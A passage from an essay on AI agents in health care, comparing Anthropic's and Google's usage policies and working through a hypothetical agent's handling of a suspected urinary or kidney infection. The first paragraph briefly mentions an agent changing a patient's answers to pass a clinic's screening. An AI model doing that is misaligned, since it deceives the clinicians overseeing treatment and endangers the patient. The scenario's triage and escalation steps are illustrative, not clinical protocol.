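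For equipment that gives drugs to a patient, such as an insulin pump, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop the equipment at any time and a controller, independent of the model, that enforces the dose limits. Anthropic also bars users from getting around other platforms' guardrails or terms, which would cover an agent that changed its answers to pass a clinic's screening.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much looser on this point. It prohibits automated health care decisions without human supervision if they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Giving a woman an antibiotic she wants is hard to describe as harming her rights, even if she doesn't need it. But the policy also requires users to obey the law, so it doesn't permit unlicensed prescribing.

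These policies are a poor guide to what a company's own chatbot will answer. ChatGPT kept discussing users' health after OpenAI put the clause about licensed advice into its terms in October 2025, as the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* states, although many users had concluded that it would stop. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats such wording mainly as a way to shift liability to users. The policies are more useful against businesses, which can lose access to the model their product depends on if the AI company finds out what the agent is doing.

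### The night-time infection

The woman in Ohio may have a recurrent infection, which the English pathway excludes. In a simpler case, her last infection was two years ago, and the text, the watch readings and the hour are the same.

At two in the morning the agent should not order anything, because it has only one reported symptom and two vague readings. It can look up which clinics open early, gather the user's allergies and last kidney test, and prepare its questions. It can also keep checking her heart rate and wake her if it rises above a limit that a doctor has set. Waiting would barely delay treatment, because few pharmacies would deliver an antibiotic before breakfast.

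When she wakes at seven, the agent first asks about red flags. She has no back pain, shivering or vomiting, and her temperature is 36.8°C. She isn't pregnant and has no discharge. It hurts a lot to urinate, and her urine is cloudy. Her record shows no diabetes and a normal kidney test from March, so she fits the protocol.

In England, the agent could book her a pharmacy consultation, and the pharmacist could supply three days of nitrofurantoin under a patient group direction. In Ohio, it shows her the answers it has drafted for an online clinic, marking which came from her and which from her record. She corrects one answer and approves the fee, and then a clinician reads the form and prescribes. While she waits, the agent offers to order ibuprofen. Later it reminds her about each dose, and after 48 hours it asks whether she is better.

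Now suppose she wakes with a temperature of 38.6°C and an ache under her ribs, and has already been sick once. The agent stops asking questions at the first of these answers and doesn't open the clinic's form, because no further answer could make her suitable for the bladder treatment. It tells her that the infection may have reached her kidneys and that someone needs to see her today. When she agrees, it books her into an urgent care centre that opens at eight. It sends the centre a short summary with the times of her symptoms, her allergies and the antibiotic she took last time, and labels the watch data as wrist readings. It also tells her to go straight to an emergency department if she becomes confused or can't keep fluids down.

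She may reply that she just wants the tablets she had before. The agent can explain that they might not work in the kidneys. It can't stop her from filling in an online form herself, but it should refuse to fill one in for her if that means leaving out her back pain. If she stops answering and her heart rate keeps climbing, it should ring her sister, her named emergency contact, and call an ambulance if the sister can't reach her.
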